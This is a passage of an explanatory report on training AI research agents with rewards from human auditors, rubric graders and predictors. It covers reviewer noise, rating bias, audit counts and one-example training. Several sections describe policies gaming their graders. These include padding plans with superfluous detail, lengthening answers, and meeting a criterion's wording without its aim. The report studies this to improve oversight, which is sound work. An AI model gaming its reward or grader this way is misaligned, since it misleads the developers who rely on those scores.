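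Reviewers can also flag a paper for possible ethical problems. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Uncertainty about what deserves a flag probably explains much of the disagreement.

Comparing committees reveals a missed error only if one of them finds it. A more direct test is to plant known errors in a manuscript and count how many each reviewer reports. Such a test would also show which errors extra reviewers can help with. If each reviewer has a chance p of finding an error, and they work independently, the chance that all k of them miss it is

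(1 − p)^k

If each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of finding an error, all four will miss it 6% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, all four will miss it 81% of the time, and sixteen such reviewers will miss it 44% of the time. Training on reviewers' marks therefore puts little pressure on a policy to avoid subtle errors, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

### Ratings before and after the work

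Experts can judge a research idea in much less time than it takes to carry it out, so a developer might prefer to reward ideas on expert ratings alone. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings stay the same once the ideas are carried out. Wen and colleagues tested their predictor on the unpublished ideas from this study.

The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Reviewers had rated all the ideas in an earlier study. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then assigned the 43 ideas at random to researchers interested in the topic, who ran the experiments and wrote a short paper on each. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The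 table gives average ratings out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on every measure before any of the ideas were carried out. Their ratings then fell significantly more, leaving them behind on every measure, so their initial lead was misleading. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

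The comments help explain the change. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". When they also had the results, reviewers almost always considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures, which had rarely come up before.

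Six of the AI proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers who carried out the ideas replaced these evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money, which made the ideas less attractive. But when Si, Hashimoto and Yang left these six out, the AI ideas' ratings still fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings.

This is a bias in the ratings, so more reviewers at the idea stage would not have corrected it. Experts as a group overrated the language model's proposals, even though the model had not been trained on their ratings. A policy trained on such ratings could learn to exaggerate whatever made those proposals appealing. The ratings before and after were also only weakly correlated on most measures, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was negative.

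The better rating was far more expensive. Each project took an average of 103 hours, or about 4,400 hours for all 43, while the four or five reviews of each project took about four hours in total. At the study's rates of pay, that is about $2,660 to carry out an idea and $210 to review the result, not counting compute. The findings come from one kind of research and a language model from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for newer models or other fields.

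### Two papers that the experts rejected

Conference reviewers usually spend a few hours on a paper, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged a closer examination in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not find the papers' answers online.

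One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tabular data is becoming less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPUs. They did nearly all the engineering without help, and both experts thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable. But the experts gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

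In the paper on personality, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait and measured the trait by counting typical words, so a model could score well just by repeating the vocabulary. The expert also saw no practical use for the method, since it did no better than an existing one under equal conditions. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The expert called this conclusion "a huge leap" and thought the paper's alternative method largely repeated earlier work.

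A reward could have detected some of these problems, but not all with the same reliability.

| Problem | What could have detected it |
|---|---|
| Both papers were over the nine-page limit | A simple program |
| One paper had almost no figures | A simple program |
| Traits chosen by hand, doubtful word counts | The agent's AI reviewer, which raised both |
| A general conclusion from a few failed attempts | The agent's AI reviewer, which raised it |
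| A rival method rebuilt although its code was public | The agent's AI reviewer, which raised it |
| Which of these problems made the paper not worth publishing | The expert |

The AI reviewer was a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It found many of the faults that the experts later found, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. The agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models' reviews also focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

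Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it was right each time. But as they point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Such a reviewer would give group-relative training no signal. A useful one would have to tell a poor paper from a slightly better one, which this study could not test. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. Using that tool to reward a policy would have done little to improve it.

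The evidence covers only two questions. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. One remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That is a fair comment from a colleague, but it is a questionable standard for a reward because a good answer may take a different route. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw most of the same failures, and plan to test newer models.

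Using this kind of audit as a reward would be extremely expensive. One group of eight attempts could use $24,000 of model time, and experts would then need days to review each paper. Each new task would also need an unpublished study whose authors were willing to help.

### Training on expert-labelled questions

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, made expert judgement affordable by applying it to a much smaller piece of work. They trained a model to ask the kind of question that a good reviewer asks about a paper. Experts read papers submitted to ICLR and marked questions about them without knowing whether a person or a language model had written each one. A question could earn one point for each of three criteria:

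- **Effort:** answering it takes real thought.
- **Evidence:** it is backed by specific content in the paper.
- **Grounding:** it concerns this paper's actual methods or claims and would not fit almost any other paper.

The experts labelled 572 questions. Sharma and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model by adding small trainable parts to an existing language model with 20 billion parameters. Training took less than half an hour on one GPU. On labelled questions kept out of training, the reward model agreed with the experts 72% of the time, averaged over the three criteria. GPT-5, which was not trained on the labels, agreed 53% of the time.

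The 72% accuracy alone doesn't show how much the reward model learned, because most questions written by language models fail all three criteria. In the study's human evaluation, questions from people and three language models met the criteria so rarely that always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The reward model's test questions may have met them at a different rate.

Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model in group-relative training of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average score out of three.

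| Source of the questions | Marked by experts | Marked by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| IntelliAsk | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | – | 0.28 |

Training nearly doubled the score given by the reward model, from 0.28 to 0.55. The experts did not mark the untrained model's questions, so the only direct measure of the improvement is the reward that training was designed to raise. The other rows are somewhat reassuring, because the reward model ranked the three models in the same order as the experts did and gave IntelliAsk slightly lower marks than they did. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, those marks would probably have been higher than the experts'.

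Imitating good examples worked much less well, as it had for Lin and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on questions written by human reviewers. It learned to sound like a reviewer, but its score rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. A model of the same size trained with the reward model reached 0.17.

Even after training, IntelliAsk's questions earned less than half as many points as the human reviewers' did. They did worst on evidence, where 13% met the standard, compared with 46% of the human questions. The three criteria also don't measure whether a question identifies a real problem. A thoughtful, specific question based on a misunderstanding of the paper could earn full marks, and only an expert who knew the subject well would notice.

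## Rubrics marked by another model

Sharma and colleagues needed an expert for every label, which kept their training set small. Published papers also contain expert standards, since each one records what its authors had to get right. A rubric lists these standards as criteria, and a language model, called the grader, can mark any number of attempts against it.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a model to write plans for how a researcher would pursue a given goal. Nobody carried the plans out, so the reward depended entirely on the text.

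### Criteria taken from published papers

Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, read each paper and wrote up to three training examples. Each example contains a research goal, 15 criteria that a good plan must meet, and a reference solution that summarises what the paper did. The goal describes the problem the researchers faced, including their constraints, without revealing their answer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut the criteria to ten and chose the best example from each paper. The machine-learning set has 6,872 goals for training, all from papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR. Goel and colleagues built two more sets, one from medical papers and one from preprints in eight subjects.

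The policy, Qwen3-30B, receives only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the criteria and the reference solution. These help it mark plans that it could not have written.

The grader starts by listing the plan's weaknesses, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. For each criterion, it finds the relevant part of the plan and names any of seven general guidelines which that part breaks. The guidelines require the plan to:

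- satisfy the whole criterion
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and complexity
- raise no ethical problems
- be consistent throughout

A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

reward = criteria met / number of criteria − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or the policy fails to mark it off from its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. In tests with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy, the full method scored 29.7%, compared with 20.9% without the paper's own criteria and 19.8% without the guidelines.

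Experts took no part in the training. The 100 training steps behind the main result required marking at least 6,400 plans. At the pace of the expert study described below, one person would have needed about 2,400 hours to mark them.

### Marking one plan

One test goal is to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The method must be automatic, handle many tools and keep up with changes to them.

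Suppose a policy proposes that a language model write ten test calls for each tool, run all of them every night, and rewrite the documentation wherever a call fails. The model would stop rewriting a page once two successive versions were nearly identical. The table shows how a grader might mark this invented plan on five of the goal's ten criteria, with the criteria shortened.

| Criterion | Relevant part of the plan | Guideline broken | Met |
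|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | The model writes and runs the tests | None | Yes |
| Learns from how models use the tools | It rewrites pages after failed calls | None | Yes |
| Handles many tools at little extra cost | It retests every tool nightly, changed or not | Needless cost | No |
| Explores varied uses of each tool | "The test calls will be diverse" | Specific details | No |
| Compares versions to decide when to stop | It stops when two versions nearly match | None | Yes |

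The plan meets three of the five criteria, so its reward is 0.6. In a group with an average reward of 0.45, its advantage is +0.15. If the plan ran to 800 words, its reward would be −0.4.

An answer can satisfy the wording of a criterion without achieving its aim. The policy could probably meet the fourth criterion by adding one sentence, such as a promise to discard any test call more than 90% similar to an earlier one. The plan would then have a specific method for producing varied tests, but only an experiment could show whether the method works, and the grader doesn't run one.

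Another of the ten criteria requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, which is presumably the original paper's approach. A plan that achieved the goal with a different method would lose the mark, even if it worked better.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues tested the result once, at the end of the project, by recruiting 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in total.

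The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of these judgements (±5.3 points). When all three experts agreed, its plan won 31 times and lost twice. The improvement was consistent but modest, with the average score rising from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also compared the plans on five separate questions.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
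| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The experts still expected them to lead to better results, but Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that forecasts about work nobody has done can be too optimistic. Forecasts for complicated plans may be especially prone to this, because researchers may replace demanding parts with easier ones when they carry out the plan.

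Imitation failed here, as it had for Lin and colleagues and for Sharma and colleagues. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on the reference solutions lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model picked up the style of the solutions, down to the first word, but stopped meeting requirements stated outright in the goal.

### Higher marks without better plans

The policy's own grader gave it higher marks as training went on. Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 mark plans for a separate set of goals, and from about step 120 Claude Sonnet 4's marks no longer followed the grader's. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the smaller grader to mark them too highly. The policy's grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less so. The experts' answers on feasibility support Claude Sonnet 4's marks.

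Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The experts saw only that version, so the study doesn't show when their preference would have peaked. Claude Sonnet 4 is a doubtful substitute for the experts, because its choice of the better plan overall matched the majority of them on only 50% of the goals. GPT-5 matched the majority on 75%, but always choosing the trained model's plan would have done so on roughly 70%.

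Outside machine learning, the evidence comes only from model graders, and it conflicts. Training on medical papers raised the rubric marks Claude Sonnet 4 gave on medical goals from 38.8% to 43.5%. But when the same model compared the plans side by side, it preferred the trained policy's plan only 28.5% of the time. Its preferences were similar on the preprints, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained policy's plans on both sets. A plan can evidently meet more criteria and still look worse overall. The policy trained on medical papers also improved its marks on machine-learning goals by 15%, so much of what it learned was probably general, such as adding detail. The marks alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better planning.

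The policy could raise its score by writing longer plans, because a longer plan touches on more criteria and model graders tend to favour long answers. In early experiments the plans grew much longer. The 750-word limit stopped this growth, but the policy could still fill the space with unnecessary specifics.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric may not cover a trick that the policy discovers halfway through training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *DR Tulu* by adding and removing criteria as training went on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers, then write long answers with citations to open-ended questions.

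Each criterion has a weight, which can be negative if the criterion describes a fault. A grader gives each answer a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose an answer gets 1 on a criterion with weight 2, and 0.5 on a criterion with weight 1. It also has a fault with weight −1. Its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write initial criteria, which remain in use throughout. Each training step then has four parts:

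1. The policy answers the question several times.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the material the policy found and the current criteria, then writes new criteria. Some reward a strength or a fact that the current list misses, and others penalise a fault.
3. GPT-4.1-mini marks every answer against the criteria.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps a limited number from the top.

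For example, four answers to a medical question might get these marks:

| Added criterion | Marks | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the latest trial | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Explains why studies conflict | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.22 | Kept if there is room |
| Defines the disease | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Copies sources word for word (a fault) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |

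Deleting criteria that don't separate the answers reduces the amount of marking, but the last row shows a weakness of the rule. Copying text from a source is an easy way to make a citation match its claim, and Shao and colleagues give it as an example of a trick a negative criterion can suppress. But if every answer copies, the criterion no longer separates them and the system deletes it. The system also deletes a criterion that no answer meets yet, however important, unless it was on the initial list.

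Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, in a run that took 27,000 GPU-hours. Changing the criteria accounts for only a small part of this gain. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, changing them added up to 2 points more than keeping the initial criteria fixed, although the gap was still widening as training went on.

It also mattered what the author of the rubric knew. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric:

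| Rubric used in training | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 54.8 |
| Criteria written from the model's memory | 55.6 |
| Criteria written after a web search | 56.7 |

People wrote or checked the criteria in these benchmarks, so the results are better evidence than the training reward. But they don't show whether experts would prefer the answers from a model trained with changing criteria. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results. The training reward is hard to interpret because a score of 0.6 late in training may be based on different criteria from a score of 0.6 at the start.

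### Checkers that reject correct answers

A grader can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers and six wrong ones, and a faulty checker accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other seven answers. The group's average reward is 0.125. The accepted answer has an advantage of +0.875, and the rest, including both correct answers, have −0.125. Training then makes the accepted mistake more common.

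If the checker rejects all eight answers, the developer sees a score of zero and can't tell from it whether the checker is wrong or the task is too hard for the policy. Longer training helps with the random rejections that Egashira and colleagues tested, but it doesn't help here because the checker never rewards a right answer.

An easy way to test a checker is to run it on an answer known to be right. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this test in an experiment where AI agents created new benchmarks. The system accepted a benchmark only if the agent's reference solution scored at least 0.9, and otherwise sent it back for repair. The test can miss a checker that accepts the reference solution but rejects other correct answers, which is a likely fault when the criteria come from a single paper.

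Claude Sonnet 4 judged that Goel and colleagues' reference solutions for the validation goals met only 24.1% of the criteria, fewer than the plans of the trained 4-billion-parameter policy met. They attribute this to the solutions, because Llama 4 Maverick had left out important details when summarising the papers. But strict marking may also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 marked a criterion as met only about a third of the time when most experts considered it met, but marked it as unmet at least 96% of the time when they considered it unmet. The experts often accepted a criterion that a plan had addressed imperfectly, so part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Such strictness matters most when every plan fails a criterion, because the marks then don't reflect real differences between the plans.

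### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Li and colleagues found that language models are poor judges of expert prose. They took good computer-science papers, removed one section from each and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 chose the model's section over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The model's version scored higher every time when graded with rubrics that a model had generated for each section.

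Rubrics generated this way tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results. A section could then score well by summarizing the whole paper, while the published section lost marks for details its authors had deliberately left out.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues assume that the published section is better and look for rubrics that score it higher. One language model writes the rubrics from a set of instructions. Another identifies where those rubrics favour the model-written section and revises the instructions. The aim is to widen the gap between the two sections' scores "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a trial with eight papers for learning and five for testing, the published sections of the test papers scored 4.2 points below the model-written ones at first and 2.8 points above them after five revisions of the instructions. The learned rubrics rewarded a clear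 focus and careful selection instead of coverage.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics, learned a second set to expose its remaining faults, and trained it again. They used a third set only for testing. The published sections score 10 on each set by definition.

| Qwen3.5-27B | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
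| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the score on the rubrics used for training, lowered it on the second set and left it unchanged on the third. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy the training rubrics without writing better overall. The second round trained on the first two sets, and the score on the third rose from 8.4 to 9.6. This rise is more convincing because the policy had not trained on those rubrics. Li and colleagues also compared sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons. They know these papers well, but they also developed the method, and so few comparisons are only preliminary evidence.

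On the second rubrics, eight of the ten models in the comparison scored above the published sections, which is the error the method was meant to remove. Li and colleagues designed these rubrics to expose the faults of one trained policy, and other models presumably have different faults.

Graders also missed changes in style. In a fiction version of the experiment, training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Li and colleagues added a second reward from a simple program that measures features such as sentence length and punctuation. This reduced the average to 20 words without changing the rubric score. Length had to be controlled separately here as well, because without a target, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it.

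This reward is for good writing. The policy receives the rest of a finished paper and must base every claim on it, so it cannot improve the experiments. If the paper's main comparison is unfair, a concise, well-focused account of the results can still score highly. Deciding what to emphasise is only a small part of a researcher's job.

The same idea might extend to research decisions. A policy could read a paper's question and early results and propose the next experiment, and the rubrics could favour what the researchers did. But assuming that the expert's version is better would be less safe here. Papers mostly report the route the researchers took, and a different experiment might have been more informative. A policy that became better than the experts would also lose marks, because the rubrics are designed to score the experts higher.

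### Auditing the grader

Because a model marks the plans, a developer can have experts check the grader instead of marking every plan. The experts would judge a sample of the policy's latest plans, and the developer would look for patterns in where the grader disagrees with their judgments.

In the study by Goel and colleagues, the drop in feasibility appeared only because the experts answered separate questions; it was not visible in the overall preference of 70%. If an audit found such a drop, the developer could give cost more weight in the reward or have a stronger model mark it. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so the developer could remove or rewrite the others.

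A gradual decline is harder to detect. If two versions of a policy each went through a 225-hour comparison with the untrained model, the difference between their results would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Showing the experts plans from both versions side by side is more efficient. A stronger model's marks can suggest when to do this, and Goel and colleagues used such marks to choose their stopping point. But they point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader and would need human experts instead.

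Random samples also miss rare tricks. If 1% of plans use a trick, a random sample of 100 plans has a 37% chance of missing it. The highest-marked plans are a better place to look, as Lin and colleagues found with top-rated proposals.

Experts who read the plans cannot catch errors that they share with the grader. To find those errors, the developer would have to run some of the experiments.

One expert finding can correct many marks if the developer turns it into a new criterion. For example, if an expert notices that plans are gaining marks through needless detail, the developer could add a criterion that penalises this, which the grader would apply to every later plan. This works only if the grader can recognise the fault. Goel and colleagues' grader already had a guideline against unnecessary complexity, but it gave the plans better marks on that guideline as they became more complicated.

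## How many audited examples training needs

Graders and predictors can mark thousands of attempts, but a developer still needs audits to correct their errors and to check whether training has worked. Standard statistics gives the number of audits needed to measure a policy or correct a predictor. The number needed for training itself is known only from experiments, mostly on mathematics, and some of these seem to have needed almost no correct answers.

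### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures what a verdict can reveal in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share q of a policy's work passes its audit, a verdict carries on average

−q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q) bits

A pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information on average. When passes are rare, it provides much less, because nearly every verdict is the failure the developer expected. The last column of the table gives the share of eight-attempt groups in which all the verdicts agree. These groups provide no signal for group-relative training.

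| Share of work that passes | Bits per verdict | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

At a 5% pass rate, 200 verdicts carry about 57 bits. They would make up 25 groups of eight, and only eight or nine of those groups would give any signal.

Whether 57 bits is a lot depends on what the model can already do. Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 equally likely options, so a few dozen bits could in principle determine which of its existing habits a model should follow. But 57 bits is only about seven characters of plain text, far too little to describe a skill the model lacks.

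A score on a scale can carry more information than a verdict, unless it is very noisy. If quality and errors are normally distributed, a score carries half a bit when their variances are equal, and about 1.7 bits when the variance of quality is nine times larger. The auditor's written reasons carry far more. Group-relative training does not use them, but a predictor with full records in its prompt can, which may be one reason Lin and colleagues needed only 200 runs.

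### Telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training has raised a policy's success rate from 40% to 50%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For success rates a and b, the number of audits for each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

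The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, n is about 385. At 40 hours per audit, that is 15,400 hours for each policy, or 30,800 for both.

| Success rates | Audits per policy | Expert hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 | 4,400 |
| 50% and 30% | 91 | 7,280 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 30,800 |
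| 50% and 45% | 1,562 | 124,960 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Giving both policies the same tasks reduces the number needed, because some tasks are hard for both. If their results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, about 193 tasks are enough to detect a ten-point difference.

Training doesn't need this much certainty about each comparison, because it combines many small updates that point in roughly the right direction. But a developer who can't detect a ten-point change also can't tell when the proxy and the true quality start to diverge.

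### When the auditors make mistakes

Suppose auditors give the wrong verdict at random on a fraction e of the work. Then

observed success rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true success rate

With an error rate of e = 0.3, a true rate of 50% still looks like 50%, but 40% looks like 46%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to four. The number of audits needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so errors multiply that number by about 1 / (1 − 2e)².

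| Wrong verdicts | Factor | Audits per policy for 50% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 385 |
| 13% | 1.8 | about 700 |
| 20% | 2.8 | about 1,070 |
| 30% | 6.25 | about 2,400 |
| 40% | 25 | about 9,600 |

The 13% is the simple estimate for one NeurIPS committee, so even a panel of several reviewers nearly doubles the number needed.

A developer might audit each piece of work three times and take the majority verdict. At e = 0.3, this lowers the error rate to 21.6% and the factor to 3.1, but tripling the audits per piece brings the total to 9.3 times the original number. Auditing new work once requires fewer audits, at 6.25 times the original number. Repeat audits are more worthwhile when the work takes much longer than the audit, as when Si, Hashimoto and Yang's participants spent 103 hours on a project that a reviewer could read in about an hour.

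Auditors may also accept bad work and reject good work at different rates. The factor then becomes 1/J², where

J = 1 − share of bad work accepted − share of good work rejected

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that such errors mainly slow training down as long as J is positive. When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information, and when J is negative, they push the policy the wrong way. Two auditors with the same J can still do different amounts of harm. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the programming experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, the final score was 20.8 without errors. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

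All of this assumes random mistakes, not ones that the auditors share.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A developer with a predictor can audit a random share p of the attempts and use the results to correct the rewards:

- **Audited attempt:** corrected score = predicted score + (true score − predicted score) / p
- **Any other attempt:** corrected score = predicted score

Suppose the predictor gives ten attempts 0.55 each, and all of them are really worth 0.40. With p = 0.1, the developer audits one. Its corrected score is 0.55 − 0.15/0.1 = −0.95, while the other nine keep 0.55. The average of the ten is then 0.40, the true value. Dividing by p exactly offsets how rarely audits happen, so the corrected scores are unbiased over the random choice of audits, whatever the predictor.

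The price is extra noise, as the −0.95 suggests. If the predictor is off by d, the correction is d/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its average is d and its variance is d²/p − d². Averaged over all attempts,

added variance = (1 − p)/p × mean squared prediction error

At p = 0.1, the multiplier is nine. The table assumes that 200 of 2,000 attempts are audited and that true scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The last column shows how many audits would be needed to measure the average score equally precisely without a predictor.

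| Predictor | Mean squared error | Added variance | Worth as many audits as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 820 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.56 | 200 |
| Guesses with the right mean and spread | 0.125 | 1.13 | 105 |
| None (every prediction is 0) | 0.313 | 2.81 | 43 |

With a good predictor, 200 audits are as useful as about 820 without one. A predictor no better than guessing cuts the audits' value by nearly half, so the developer would do better to ignore it.

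Statisticians know this approach as prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled dataset with many predictions to get valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about how the predictor works. For an average, the estimate is the mean prediction on the unlabelled data plus the mean error on the labelled data (*PERRY*, 2025). Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data from fields such as genomics and astronomy.

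The table's lower rows show that poor predictions can give wider intervals than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adapting to the quality of the predictions. One way to adapt is to multiply every prediction, including those in the correction, by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of zero removes the predictions, leaving the plain average of the audited scores. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes such a weight for surveys that supplement a few people's answers with a language model's.

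Training is harder than estimating an average. The audits must come from the current policy, because the predictor's errors change as the policy does. The algorithm must not clip the corrected scores or divide them by the spread of their group, since either step can bring the bias back. The developer must also know each attempt's chance of being audited. The chance could be 50% for the highest-rated attempts and 5% for the rest, for example, if the developer divides their corrections by 0.5 and 0.05 respectively. But it can't be zero for any attempt, so auditing only the top-rated attempts doesn't give an unbiased reward.

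Yang and colleagues' method audits about 10% of groups. Its monotone map adds much less noise than dividing by p but leaves some bias, because it treats all programs with the same predicted score alike.

### One problem and two million checks

One example can be enough for training, although these calculations suggest that it needs hundreds or thousands of audits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems that included that one. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

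Training on a single problem still required many checks. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. Training on one of the problems, about the force of wind on a sail, gave its best MATH500 result after 1,860 steps. By then, a program had checked about 1.9 million attempts. Checking them took almost no effort because every attempt had the same known answer. An open research question has no answer key, so each attempt would need its own audit, and 1.9 million audits would take 76 million hours. Wang and colleagues also say that their method doesn't save computation and may need more.

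The model learned very little mathematics from the sail problem. Before training, it could usually do every step except the last, a cube root, and 58% of its attempts ended with 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer properly. The untrained model often repeated itself at the end of a response or left out the box for the final answer. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a reward that checked only whether a program could find an answer, right or wrong. Training on the same problem with this reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to be correct. The simpler reward thus produced about 80% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH500 and about two-thirds of its gain across the six tests.

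They also changed the answer key for the sail problem:

| Answer that earned the reward | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the original key) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 929725 (the model never gives it) | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |

Training on an impossible answer did less harm than training on a plausible wrong one, because no attempt earned a reward for giving the impossible answer. With the plausible wrong answer, 4, training reinforced the model's mistakes. The gain with the impossible answer probably came from another part of the training objective, which encourages varied output and raised accuracy to 63.4% by itself.

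The results were weaker on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the full set raised it only to 43.2%.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better still. The gains from the mathematics problem are hard to explain as learning new facts, since it contains no chemistry.

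### Random rewards

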